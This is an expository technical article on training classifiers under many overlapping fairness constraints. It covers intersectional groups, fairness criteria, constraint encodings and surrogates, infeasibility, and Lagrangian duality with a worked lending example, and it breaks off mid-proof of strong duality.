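# Training under many overlapping fairness constraints with Lagrangian duality and stochastic subgradient methods

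## Fairness constraints and overlapping groups

Fairness-constrained training fits a machine-learning model to predict as accurately as possible while keeping its treatment of different groups of people within set limits. For example, a bank might want a model that predicts loan repayment well but keeps every group's approval rate within five percentage points of the overall rate. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, define fairness as the prevention of unjustified disparities in model outcomes across individuals or groups, and call it essential in hiring, lending, healthcare and criminal justice. The disparities can come from historical data that record unequal treatment, or from how people collect and label the data. A model trained only for accuracy tends to reproduce such patterns wherever they help it predict.

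Here, a group is any set of people who share one or more attributes, such as women, people over 60, or women over 60. One person therefore belongs to many groups at once. Most early work on fair classification dealt with a single attribute, and often with only two groups. What follows addresses the harder problem of enforcing fairness constraints on a large number of overlapping groups.

### Training a classifier

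A classifier is a function that takes a description of a person (income, past payments and so on) and returns a label, here 0 or 1. The training data consist of $n$ past cases, each a description $x_i$ with its true label $y_i$. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on how bad a prediction is. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which equals 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so that its average over the data is the error rate. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing, from a family of models $f_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, the one with the lowest average loss on the training data:

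$$\min_\theta F(\theta), \qquad F(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

"Empirical" means that the loss is averaged over the data. We want to minimize the expected loss over the whole population, but we don't know the population's distribution, so we use this average instead. In practice, we also replace the 0–1 loss, because it is flat almost everywhere and its slope doesn't show which way to adjust $\theta$. A common replacement is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-yz})$, where $z$ is the model's numerical score and the label $y$ is −1 or 1.

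Training software lowers $F$ in many small steps. The gradient $\nabla F(\theta)$ is the vector of partial derivatives of $F$ with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction $F$ rises fastest, so a small enough step the opposite way lowers $F$. Gradient descent repeats the update $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla F(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.

How reliably such steps minimize $F$ depends on its shape. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, as with a bowl. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global one, so a method that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck at a point that is only the lowest nearby. The average logistic loss is convex in the parameters of a linear model, but generally not in those of a neural network.

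Some functions have kinks, where no gradient exists. For these there is the subgradient, which the lecture notes of Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, define as any vector $g$ such that

$$F(\theta') \ge F(\theta) + g^\top(\theta' - \theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta'.$$

The subgradient $g$ is the slope of a plane that touches the graph at $\theta$ and stays on or below it everywhere. The absolute value function has a kink at zero, and every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient there. The most important example for fairness is the maximum of several functions, such as the largest of many constraint violations. If the functions are convex and differentiable, the gradient of whichever one is largest at $\theta$ is a subgradient of the maximum. Computing a step to reduce the worst violation therefore requires the gradient of only one constraint, however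 many there are.

With millions of training examples, even one exact gradient takes a lot of computation. A minibatch is a small random sample of the examples, and the average gradient over it is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the full gradient, meaning that it is correct on average. Methods that use such estimates are called "stochastic". However, minibatches often miss small groups. If a group makes up 0.1% of the population, a random batch of 100 people will contain none of its members about nine times out of ten.

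### Demographic parity and equalized odds

There are dozens of formal fairness criteria. Two of them recur throughout the work on constrained training. Write $h(X)$ for the classifier's prediction, $Y$ for the true label and $A$ for a protected attribute such as sex or race. Demographic parity holds if the prediction is statistically independent of the attribute:

$$P(h(X)=1 \mid A=a) = P(h(X)=1) \quad \text{for every value } a.$$

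The left side is the group's rate, the share of its members who receive the prediction 1. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, describe the criterion as a stronger version of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, which requires the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group to be at least 80% of the highest rate among the groups.

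Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue against demographic parity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, building on earlier work by Dwork and colleagues. A bank could satisfy the criterion by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in another, as long as the approval rates matched. This can happen without ill will when the training data contain few people from the second group. The criterion also rules out perfect prediction whenever the outcome is more common in one group. If 80% of one group would repay and 60% of another, a classifier that approves exactly the people who would repay has a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups' approval rates.

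Hardt and his co-authors proposed equalized odds instead, which compares people only with others who have the same true label:

$$P(h(X)=1 \mid A=a, Y=y) = P(h(X)=1 \mid Y=y) \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } y \in \{0,1\}.$$

For $y=1$, equalized odds makes the true positive rates equal, so among people who would repay, each group has the same chance of approval. For $y=0$, it makes the false positive rates equal. A perfect classifier always satisfies the criterion. However, equalized odds treats the recorded labels as correct, so if past discrimination shaped them, enforcing the criterion perpetuates that discrimination. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it does not use the labels. Which criterion suits a task depends a good deal on how much one trusts the recorded outcomes.

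Deleting the protected attribute from the data achieves neither, because a model can recover the attribute from other features, which Hardt and colleagues call "redundant encodings". For instance, a postcode often correlates with race. A training method has to measure a group's rate to control it.

Replacing the condition $A=a$ with membership in $g$ extends both criteria to any group $g$, including groups that combine attributes. Because exact equality is unattainable on finite data, practitioners require only that each group's rate lie within a tolerance $\delta$ of the overall rate.

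### Why separate checks on sex and on race fall short

Suppose a population has 400 people, 100 in each combination of two races and two sexes. A classifier accepts every white woman and every black man, and rejects everyone else.

| | Women | Men | Rate by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Black | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Rate by sex | 50% | 50% | 50% overall |

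An auditor who checks sex and race separately finds no gap, yet each intersection, a group defined by two or more attributes together, has a positive prediction rate of either 100% or 0%. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018; first circulated in 2017) gives this example and names the phenomenon after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit a party. Checking equalized odds for each attribute separately doesn't reveal the disparity either. If half the people in every intersection have the true label 1, then men and women both have true positive rates of 50%, as do both races, and the false positive rates are also equal.

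This pattern is extreme, and no plausible lender behaves this way. An audit of 13 open language models by Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, gives some evidence of how extreme it is. They had the models answer questionnaire items about 10,000 synthetic Indian personas, then tested 738 pairs of identity values for an interaction, meaning a departure from the sum of the two separate effects. On average, only 3.0% of the pairs showed one. The audit covers what models attribute to people, not whom they accept, so it is at best a rough guide to lending or hiring.

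But an intersection can breach a limit even when the effects of the attributes add up without interacting. Suppose the overall acceptance rate is 50%, being a woman and being black each lower the rate by 5 points, and being a man and being white each raise it by 5. If the four intersections are equal in size, women and black people each have a rate of 45%, which a tolerance of 5 points permits. Black women have a rate of 40%, and a check on each attribute alone misses this 10-point gap, which is twice the tolerance.

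Real systems have shown such gaps. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis systems and found error rates up to 34 percentage points higher for women with darker skin than for men with lighter skin, according to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues report in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) that the disparity at the intersections exceeded the sum of the separate disparities by sex and skin tone. Kearns and colleagues also report that standard learning methods, applied to real data with no intent to discriminate, produced subgroup violations similar to those in their toy example.

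### Counting the groups

The obvious response is to constrain the intersections as well, but the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes. With $d$ two-valued attributes, there are $2^d$ groups that fix every attribute, and these do not overlap. But someone may also care about groups that fix only some of the attributes, such as women over 60 of any race. Each attribute can then be fixed at either value or left open, which gives $3^d$ combinations (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020, *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*). One of these leaves every attribute open and is the whole population, so $3^d - 1$ groups remain.

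| Binary attributes | Single-attribute groups | Full intersections | Groups that fix any subset | Groups per person | Inequalities for equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 26 | 7 | 104 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 59,048 | 1,023 | 236,192 |

The last column follows from the definition. Equalized odds compares two rates for each group, and keeping each comparison within a tolerance takes an upper and a lower bound, so each group needs four inequalities. Demographic parity compares only one rate, so each group needs two.

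Real attributes often have more than two values, which increases the number of groups further. Using US Census data from California, Němeček and colleagues counted 1,229 possible groups from four protected attributes in one dataset and 56,008,799 from twelve in another. The second dataset has 138,554 people, or about one for every 400 groups. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark, also built on US Census data, that defines up to 5.7 billion groups.

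### What overlap changes

When groups overlap, a bank has to solve their fairness constraints together. If the groups were disjoint, it could set a separate approval threshold or train a separate model for each one without changing the other groups' rates. But with sex, race and age as binary attributes, a black woman over 60 belongs to seven groups, counting intersections, and changing her prediction from reject to accept raises the approval rate of all seven. If the rate for women is too low and the rate for people over 60 is too high, accepting her helps with one constraint and hurts with the other. If women, black people and people over 60 each had their own model, it would also be unclear which should decide her case. Okoroafor (2026) likewise notes in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* that separate training fails once groups overlap or become too numerous to list.

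One way around this is to split the population into its full intersections and constrain each of these cells. Any larger group's rate is a weighted average of the rates of the cells inside it, so if every cell lies within the tolerance, every group does too. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that fairness on the full intersections implies fairness on the overlapping groups under weak conditions, but that fairness on single attributes does not imply fairness on the intersections.

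With ten binary attributes and 10,000 people, a full intersection contains about ten people on average. A rate near 50%, estimated from ten people, has a standard error of roughly 16 points, far larger than a tolerance of 5. Real populations are also spread unevenly, and many intersections are empty. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, prove a lower bound for a closely related task, where the goal is low loss in every group rather than equal rates. Splitting the data into regions of fixed group membership and training on each performs poorly when there are many groups, whereas the excess loss of a method that learns from all the data jointly grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. Their theorem does not cover rate constraints, but small intersections have the same shortage of data in both tasks.

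Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so that tiny groups, whose rates nobody can measure well, count for little. With this weighting, keeping every cell within the limit no longer guarantees that the larger groups made up of those cells are within it. Suppose women fill 512 cells, each 1/1,024 of the population, and every one of those cells falls 5 points below the overall rate. Each cell's weighted gap is about 0.00005, far below a limit of 0.01, but the weighted gap for women as a whole is 0.025, which breaches it. The coarse and fine groups therefore both need their own constraints.

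### The general problem

All of this fits one template. Let $F(\theta)$ be the average loss, as before, and let $c_j(\theta)$ be the amount by which the model exceeds the $j$-th limit, so that a value of zero or less means the limit holds. The task is

$$\min_\theta F(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_j(\theta) \le 0, \quad j = 1, \dots, m.$$

For demographic parity, one such $c_j$ would be a group's rate minus the overall rate minus $\delta$. The criteria above can all take this form, and a single matrix can represent all the constraints, though most methods need smooth surrogates for rates that have no useful gradient.

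An older approach adds a penalty for unfairness to the loss and tunes the penalty's weight by hand. Kliachkin and colleagues relay an objection from Cotter and others that the right weight varies between datasets and that it is hard to tell from the weights what tradeoffs the finished model makes. A constraint specifies the goal directly, for example a gap of at most 5 points. The objection is stronger with thousands of groups, because nobody can tune thousands of weights by hand.

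Two families of methods solve the constrained problem. Lagrangian methods, which include the reductions and primal-dual algorithms, attach a non-negative weight, called a multiplier, to each constraint and adjust the multipliers during training, raising those whose constraints are violated. Switching subgradient methods check the constraints at each step without using multipliers, then take a step to lower the loss if the constraints nearly hold or to reduce a violation if they do not. In their simplest forms, both need more computation as $m$ grows, since Lagrangian methods store and update $m$ multipliers and switching methods have to evaluate $m$ constraints to find a violated one. When even listing the groups is impractical, a procedure called an auditor can replace the list by searching for the group with the worst violation.

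## Writing fairness goals as inequalities

A constrained training problem needs each fairness goal written as a formula with a limit. Agarwal and colleagues put all the limits into one matrix inequality:

$$M\mu(h) \le c.$$

The vector $\mu(h)$ holds conditional averages. Its $j$-th entry is

$$\mu_j(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,g_j(h(X),X,A,Y) \,\big|\, \mathcal{E}_j\,\big],$$

where $g_j$ is a function with values between 0 and 1 and $\mathcal{E}_j$ is an event, such as being a woman. Each row of $M$ combines some of these averages into one constraint, and the matching entry of $c$ is its limit. For a rate, $g_j$ is simply the prediction $h(X)$.

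Take demographic parity over sex and race, each with two values, and a tolerance of $\delta$ around the overall rate. There are four groups and the whole population, so $\mu(h)$ has five entries. Each group needs an upper and a lower limit, which gives eight rows:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}
1&0&0&0&-1\\
-1&0&0&0&1\\
0&1&0&0&-1\\
0&-1&0&0&1\\
0&0&1&0&-1\\
0&0&-1&0&1\\
0&0&0&1&-1\\
0&0&0&-1&1
\end{pmatrix}
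\begin{pmatrix}\mu_{\text{women}}\\ \mu_{\text{men}}\\ \mu_{\text{black}}\\ \mu_{\text{white}}\\ \mu_{\text{all}}\end{pmatrix}
\le
\begin{pmatrix}\delta\\ \delta\\ \delta\\ \delta\\ \delta\\ \delta\\ \delta\\ \delta\end{pmatrix}.
$$

A black woman counts towards three of the five averages, which is allowed because the events need not be disjoint. Adding black women as a separate group takes one more entry in $\mu(h)$ and two more rows. In the earlier example of 400 people, where the classifier accepts only white women and black men, all five averages are 0.5 and the eight rows hold even with $\delta = 0$. The new entry is 0, so the new lower limit holds only if $\delta \ge 0.5$. Equalized odds has the same structure, with events such as "is a woman and has the true label 1".

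*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) lists a dozen or so other goals that fit this form, including a minimum accuracy for every group and "no lost benefits", which requires a new model to approve each group at least as often as the model it replaces. The four-fifths rule concerns a ratio, but *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) multiplies it out to $0.8\,\mu_a - \mu_b \le 0$, with a second inequality for the opposite order.

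### Criteria that condition on the prediction

The event $\mathcal{E}_j$ may depend on a person's attributes and true label, but not on the classifier. This excludes predictive parity and calibration, which both condition on the classifier's output. Predictive parity requires that, among the people a classifier approves, the same share of each group has the true label 1. Calibration requires the same of people who receive the same score.

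The restriction keeps the averages linear, which the reductions approach depends on. A randomised classifier draws one classifier $h$ from a distribution $Q$ for each prediction, and its averages are $\mu_j(Q) = \sum_h Q(h)\mu_j(h)$, because each average runs over the same people for every $h$. If the event depends on $h$, this equation no longer holds. Suppose one classifier approves 10 members of a group, of whom 9 repay (90%), and another approves 90, of whom 45 repay (50%). Choosing between the classifiers by a coin toss for each prediction approves 50 people on average, of whom 27 repay. The share that repays is then 54%, whereas the average of the two classifiers' shares is 70%.

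A fixed floor on this share, known as precision, can still be written as a linear constraint. Precision of at least $\kappa$ means that the number of correct approvals minus $\kappa$ times the number of approvals is not negative. Equal precision in two groups is harder to require, since both denominators change with the classifier and multiplying out leaves products of rates. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) handles such non-convex comparisons by placing fixed lower and upper limits on each group's metric and using that easier problem as a subroutine. Cotter and colleagues note that violating the multiplied-out floor by a small amount does not directly imply a small loss of precision. The loss can be large if the classifier approves few people.

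### Three ways to compare groups

Three common ways to write "these $p$ groups should have similar rates" are to compare every pair of groups, to compare each group with the population, and to compare each group with a single reference group. The table gives the number of comparisons for all groups that can be defined from three binary attributes and from ten.

| Encoding | Comparisons | 26 groups | 59,048 groups |
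|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | $p(p-1)/2$ | 325 | 1,743,303,628 |
| Each group and the population | $p$ | 26 | 59,048 |
| Each group and a reference group | $p-1$ | 25 | 59,047 |

*OmniFair* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2021), a system for training classifiers under fairness limits that the user declares, compares every pair of groups using one shared tolerance. This matches the everyday meaning of equal treatment most closely, but becomes impractical with many overlapping groups because the number of pairs grows quadratically. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) avoids this growth by comparing each group with a reference group.

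The shorter encodings imply pairwise limits, but looser ones. If two groups' rates $r_g$ and $r_{g'}$ are each within $\delta$ of the overall rate $r$, then

$$|r_g - r_{g'}| \le |r_g - r| + |r - r_{g'}| \le 2\delta.$$

A tolerance of 5 points around the overall rate therefore allows two groups' rates to differ by up to 10 points. Similarly, if groups $i$ and $j$ have tolerances $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ around a reference group's rate, their rates can differ by up to $\gamma_i + \gamma_j$.

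Halving the tolerance restores the pairwise guarantee but rules out some acceptable models. Suppose a group with 90% of the population has a rate of 50% and the remaining 10% have a rate of 45%. The groups are 5 points apart, which a pairwise tolerance of 5 points allows. But the overall rate is 49.5%, so the smaller group is 4.5 points below it and violates the halved tolerance of 2.5 points.

The choice of benchmark also changes how noisy the constraints are. A reference group's rate enters every constraint, so if the group is small, an error in measuring its rate affects all of them. The population rate is the most reliable benchmark because it uses all the data. Kliachkin and colleagues compare each group's loss with the unweighted mean of the group losses, in which a group of ten people counts as much as a group of ten thousand.

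### Surrogates for rates

Most classifiers compute a score $z_\theta(x)$ and predict 1 if it is above zero. A small change in $\theta$ changes every score slightly, but it changes a group's rate only if someone's score crosses zero. In a group of 200 people, one person crossing changes the rate by half a percentage point. The rate is therefore piecewise constant in $\theta$, like the 0–1 loss, and gradient descent can't optimize it because its gradient is zero wherever it exists. The rate is linear in the distribution $Q$ over classifiers, as above, but not in the parameters of any single classifier.

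Gradient methods therefore need a surrogate. A popular one is the covariance between group membership and the score. With $s_i = 1$ for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, it equals

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-\bar{s})\,z_\theta(x_i) = \frac{N_0N_1}{N^2}\left(\bar{z}_1-\bar{z}_0\right),$$

where $N_1$ and $N_0$ count members and non-members, and $\bar{z}_1$ and $\bar{z}_0$ are their mean scores. Limiting the covariance thus limits the difference between mean scores, which is not the same as the difference between rates.

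Two groups can have equal mean scores but very different approval rates. For example, in group A nine people score −1 and one scores 9, while in group B nine score 1 and one scores −9. Both means are zero, so the covariance constraint holds exactly, yet a classifier that approves positive scores approves 10% of group A and 90% of group B. If every score rises by 2, the rates become 100% and 90%, so the gap falls from 80 points to 10 while the surrogate stays the same. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that such shifts never change the linear surrogate. It also argues that the problem is worse for flexible models, which can satisfy the surrogate by changing a few people's scores while leaving nearly all decisions the same. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) likewise traces much of the mismatch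 to points far from the decision boundary, like the two outliers here.

The sigmoid function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ limits the influence of outliers because its values stay between 0 and 1. Averaging $\sigma(\alpha z_\theta(x))$ over a group gives a smooth version of its rate, often called a soft rate, and a larger $\alpha$ brings the curve closer to a step. In the example before the shift, the gap in soft rates is 32 points with $\alpha = 1$ and 79 points with $\alpha = 5$, compared with a true gap of 80. But a very large $\alpha$ brings back the original problem, because the gradient almost vanishes away from the boundary.

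If every soft prediction lies within some $\gamma < 1/2$ of 0 or 1, each group's soft rate is within $\gamma$ of its true rate, so a soft gap of at most $\varepsilon$ guarantees a true gap of at most $\varepsilon + 2\gamma$. Khatti and colleagues state the bound as $\varepsilon + \gamma$, which is too small. For example, if everyone in one group has a soft prediction of 0.9 and everyone in the other has 0.1, then $\gamma$ is 0.1 and the soft gap is 80 percentage points, but the true gap is 100.

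The third substitute is the average training loss of each group, which Kliachkin and colleagues constrain because it is continuous. This also changes the goal, because similar losses mean that the model predicts about equally well for each group, even if it approves them at different rates. Restricting the average to people with a given true label brings the constraint closer to equalized odds.

### Which surrogates are convex

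If the loss and all the constraints are convex, a descent method can find the best feasible model. For a linear model with score $z = w^\top x + b$ and a convex loss, the cases are as follows.

| Constraint | Convex for a linear model? |
|---|---|
| Two-sided limit on the covariance | Yes |
| Cap on each group's average loss | Yes |
| Two-sided limit on the difference of two group losses | Generally no |
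| Limit on the difference of two sigmoid rates | Generally no |
| Limit on the difference of two true rates | Generally no |

The covariance is linear in $w$, and the intercept $b$ cancels, as *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) also derives. Because it is linear, the covariance can have both an upper and a lower limit without losing convexity. A cap on a group's loss is convex because an average of convex functions is convex. Sums of convex functions are convex too. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) replaces a limit on the $j$-th highest group error with limits on the total error of every set of $j$ groups. These limits are numerous but convex.

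A difference of two convex functions need not be convex. Suppose a model has one parameter $w$, and its average losses on two groups are $2w^2$ and $1+w^2$. At $w=1$ and $w=-1$, both groups have a loss of 2, so the gap is zero. At $w=0$, the losses are 0 and 1, so the gap is 1. A tolerance of 0.5 therefore allows $w=-1$ and $w=1$ but not $w=0$, which lies between them, so the set of allowed models is not convex. Sigmoid rates are not convex either, because the sigmoid curves upwards below zero and downwards above it.

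*Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) proposes recovering convexity with a convex surrogate for the upper limit on the gap and a concave one for the lower limit. Lohaus and colleagues found that the two limits often conflict. On a small synthetic dataset, no model satisfied both when the permitted gap was 1.13 or less, even though two rates can never differ by more than 1. Convex approximations can also be strict enough to make the model useless. In a one-variable example in *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024), two of them moved the best weight close to zero, where the model gives everyone nearly the same score. The same paper finds that models fitted to the true rates, rather than to approximations, tend to give many people scores very near zero, so slight changes in the data can undo the parity.

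Caps on group loss are thus the most mathematically convenient option, and there is also an ethical argument for them. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill et al., 2021) points out that equalising error rates may require making predictions worse for easy-to-predict groups without helping any other group. A cap never requires this. But it allows large differences between groups whose losses fall below it, so it does not suit someone whose concern is the gap itself.

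### When no model satisfies the constraints

A classifier can always satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds, however many groups there are. One that rejects everyone has a positive prediction rate of zero in every group and for either true label, so every gap is zero. Most model families contain this classifier, but the criteria may still rule out every useful one.

Caps on error, by contrast, can be impossible to meet. If 30% of the people in a group have outcomes that nothing in their description can predict, and any classifier gets at least half of them wrong, then its error on that group is at least 15% and it cannot meet a 10% cap. Diana and colleagues show that a cap shared by all groups can be met only if it is at least the minimax value, which is the lowest error that a model, possibly randomised, can achieve on its worst-off group. A cap on false positive rates alone can always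 be met by rejecting everyone, and a cap on false negative rates alone by accepting everyone, but it may be impossible to meet both at once.

Criteria can also conflict with each other. Let $b_g$ be the share of group $g$ with the true label 1. The group's approval rate is then

$$r_g = b_g \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-b_g)\cdot\text{FPR},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Under exact equalized odds these are the same in every group, so two groups' approval rates differ by $(b_g-b_{g'})(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$. If the shares differ, exact demographic parity forces TPR and FPR to be equal, which means that people who would repay are no more likely to get a loan than people who would not.

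The effect is strong even with a tolerance. If 80% of one group and 60% of another would repay, and their approval rates may differ by 5 percentage points, TPR can exceed FPR by at most 25 points. Adding intersectional groups tends to lower this limit, because the share who would repay usually varies more among small groups. If that share ranges from 40% to 90%, the same tolerance gives a limit of 10 points.

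Adding predictive parity rules out even the useless solutions, because when TPR equals FPR, the precision in each group is the share $b_g$, which differs between groups. No classifier that approves anyone can then satisfy all three criteria exactly. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees become vacuous for contradictory criteria.

Khatti and colleagues' experiments show that two fairness limits can be feasible together but greatly reduce accuracy. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000, a neural network had a training accuracy of 81.4% under a four-fifths limit and 84.6% under what they call an equal impact limit. Under both limits, its accuracy was 75.7%, barely above the 75.6% from predicting a low income for everyone. On a law school dataset, the same combination hardly reduced accuracy.

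### Choosing a tolerance

A limit on a true rate means the same thing whatever other constraints are added. Cotter and colleagues give the example of a requirement to find 80% of the positive cases in India, which means the same whether there is one other such constraint or a hundred. The meaning of a limit on the covariance, however, depends on the scale of the scores, and Khatti and colleagues note that it is hard to work out which covariance limit corresponds to a desired limit on the rates.

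Even when a constraint uses true rates, its strictness depends on whether the limit is a difference or a ratio. A 5-point tolerance around an overall approval rate of 50% keeps every group between 45% and 55%. If the overall rate is 4%, the same tolerance allows a group to receive no approvals. A four-fifths limit relative to the overall rate would require at least 3.2%. A ratio is usually more sensible when the favourable outcome is rare.

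A small tolerance can also change the kind of classifier needed. Exact equalized odds requires every group to have the same TPR and FPR, so the group that is hardest to predict limits performance on the others, and decisions may have to be randomised. In an example in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), a tolerance of 0.05 lets these rates differ between groups, and the best solution no longer needs randomisation.

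Finally, the tolerance has to suit the size of the group. A deterministic classifier can give a group of ten people a rate of 40% or 50%, but nothing in between, so it can't meet a tolerance of 3 points if the overall rate is 45%. The vector $c$ allows a separate limit for each row, and Agarwal and colleagues add slack to each limit for sampling error, so small intersections can have wider tolerances than large groups.

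## The Lagrangian and when strong duality holds

The constrained problem asks for a low loss $F(\theta)$ and for violations $c_j(\theta)$ of at most zero. The Lagrangian combines the two by putting a price on each violation:

$$L(\theta,\lambda) = F(\theta) + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\lambda_j c_j(\theta), \qquad \lambda_j \ge 0.$$

The $j$-th constraint has a multiplier $\lambda_j$. When $\lambda_j$ is positive, violating the constraint raises $L$, and satisfying it with room to spare lowers $L$. The aim is to find multipliers for which minimising $L$ without constraints leads to the best model that satisfies all of them. Whether such multipliers exist depends on the structure of the problem.

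### A lender with four cells

Suppose a lender sorts its applicants by two attributes, A and B, each with two values, into four cells of equal size. Without any fairness constraints it would choose these acceptance rates:

| | B=1 | B=2 | Rate by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A=1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| A=2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Rate by B | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.5 overall |

The lender can set each cell's rate $r_{ab}$ directly. Its loss is a quarter of the summed squared changes from the preferred rates $\hat r_{ab}$. The gap between the two A groups is 0.4 and the gap between the two B groups is 0.3, and the lender has to bring both down to 0.1. Every applicant belongs to one A group and one B group, so each cell's rate enters both constraints. The Lagrangian is

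$$L(r,\lambda) = \tfrac14\sum_{a,b}(r_{ab}-\hat r_{ab})^2 + \lambda_A(\text{gap}_A - 0.1) + \lambda_B(\text{gap}_B - 0.1).$$

Strictly, each limit also has a matching constraint that keeps the second group from exceeding the first by more than 0.1. Those two constraints are far from binding here, and leaving them out doesn't change the result.

### Two orders of play

Fix a model and look for the multipliers that make $L$ as large as possible. If the model satisfies every constraint, the best choice is to set all multipliers to zero, or at least those of constraints with room to spare, and $L$ equals the loss. If the model violates a constraint, raising that constraint's multiplier increases $L$ without limit. The maximum is therefore $F(\theta)$ for a feasible model and infinity for any other, so the original problem, called the primal, is the same as

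$$F^* = \min_\theta \max_{\lambda\ge 0} L(\theta,\lambda).$$

The dual problem reverses the order:

$$D^* = \max_{\lambda\ge 0} g(\lambda), \qquad g(\lambda) = \min_\theta L(\theta,\lambda).$$

Computing $g(\lambda)$ requires only unconstrained training on a modified loss, which is why many algorithms work on the dual. For any fixed model, $L$ is linear in $\lambda$, so $g$ is a minimum of linear functions and is therefore concave. Boyd and Vandenberghe point out in *Convex Optimization* that maximising $g$ is a convex problem even when the primal is not.

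Agarwal and colleagues describe the primal and dual problems as a game in which one player picks the model to minimize $L$ and the other picks the multipliers to maximize it. The multiplier player moves second in the primal, and the model player moves second in the dual. Moving second is never a disadvantage, because that player can respond to the other's choice, so the dual value cannot exceed the primal value.

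This fact is called weak duality, and its proof takes two lines. For any feasible $\theta$ and any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$g(\lambda) \le L(\theta,\lambda) = F(\theta) + \sum_j \lambda_j c_j(\theta)$$
$$\le F(\theta).$$

The first inequality holds because $g$ is a minimum over all models, and the second because each term in the sum is a non-negative number times a non-positive one. Maximizing the left side over $\lambda$ and minimizing the right side over feasible $\theta$ gives $D^* \le F^*$. The argument does not require convexity, so it also applies to neural networks.

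By weak duality, any set of multipliers, even a bad one, gives a lower bound $g(\lambda)$ on what any feasible model can achieve. Weak duality can also reveal conflicting constraints. Suppose two groups have the same mix of descriptions but opposite labels throughout. Any classifier's error rates on the two groups then add up to 1, so if both have a cap of 0.4, the two violations always add up to 0.2. Setting both multipliers to 100 adds 20 to the Lagrangian of every model, and setting them to 1,000 adds 200. This amount can grow without limit, so the dual value is infinite. A training method that raises the multipliers of violated constraints would never stop raising these two, so multipliers that keep growing are a warning that the caps may be incompatible.

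### Solving the four-cell problem

For given multipliers, setting the derivative of $L$ with respect to each rate to zero gives

$$r_{11} = 0.8-\lambda_A-\lambda_B, \qquad r_{12} = 0.6-\lambda_A+\lambda_B,$$
$$r_{21} = 0.5+\lambda_A-\lambda_B, \qquad r_{22} = 0.1+\lambda_A+\lambda_B.$$

The A multiplier lowers both rates in the first row of the table and raises both rates in the second, while the B multiplier does the same to the columns. The gaps become $0.4-2\lambda_A$ and $0.3-2\lambda_B$. Substituting the rates into $L$ gives the dual function

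$$g(\lambda) = 0.3\lambda_A - \lambda_A^2 + 0.2\lambda_B - \lambda_B^2.$$

Its maximum is at $\lambda_A = 0.15$ and $\lambda_B = 0.10$, where $g = 0.0225 + 0.01 = 0.0325$. The corresponding rates are 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.35. Both gaps are exactly 0.1, so these rates are feasible, and their loss is

$$\tfrac14\left(0.25^2+0.05^2+0.05^2+0.25^2\right) = 0.0325.$$

The loss equals the dual value, so by weak duality no feasible rates can achieve a lower loss. The rates and multipliers form a saddle point, meaning that no other rates lower $L$ at these multipliers and no other multipliers raise $L$ at these rates.

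Even a rough guess at the multipliers would have given a useful bound. With both at 0.1, the dual function is 0.03. The simple policy of accepting half of every cell has an objective value of 0.065, so the lender could have concluded that no better policy would lower it by more than 0.035.

### Strong duality and Slater's condition

Strong duality means that $D^* = F^*$, as in the example. It holds if the loss and all the constraints are convex and some model satisfies every inequality strictly. The second requirement, called Slater's condition, also ensures that some multipliers with finite values attain the dual value.

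The geometric proof uses the set $\mathcal A$ of all pairs $(u,t)$ for which some model violates each constraint $j$ by at most $u_j$ and has a loss of at most $t$. If the loss and the constraints are convex, so is $\mathcal A$, because averaging two models' parameters gives a model whose loss and violations are no higher than the averages of theirs. The point $(0,F^*)$ lies on the boundary of $\mathcal A$ because no feasible model has a loss below $F^*$.

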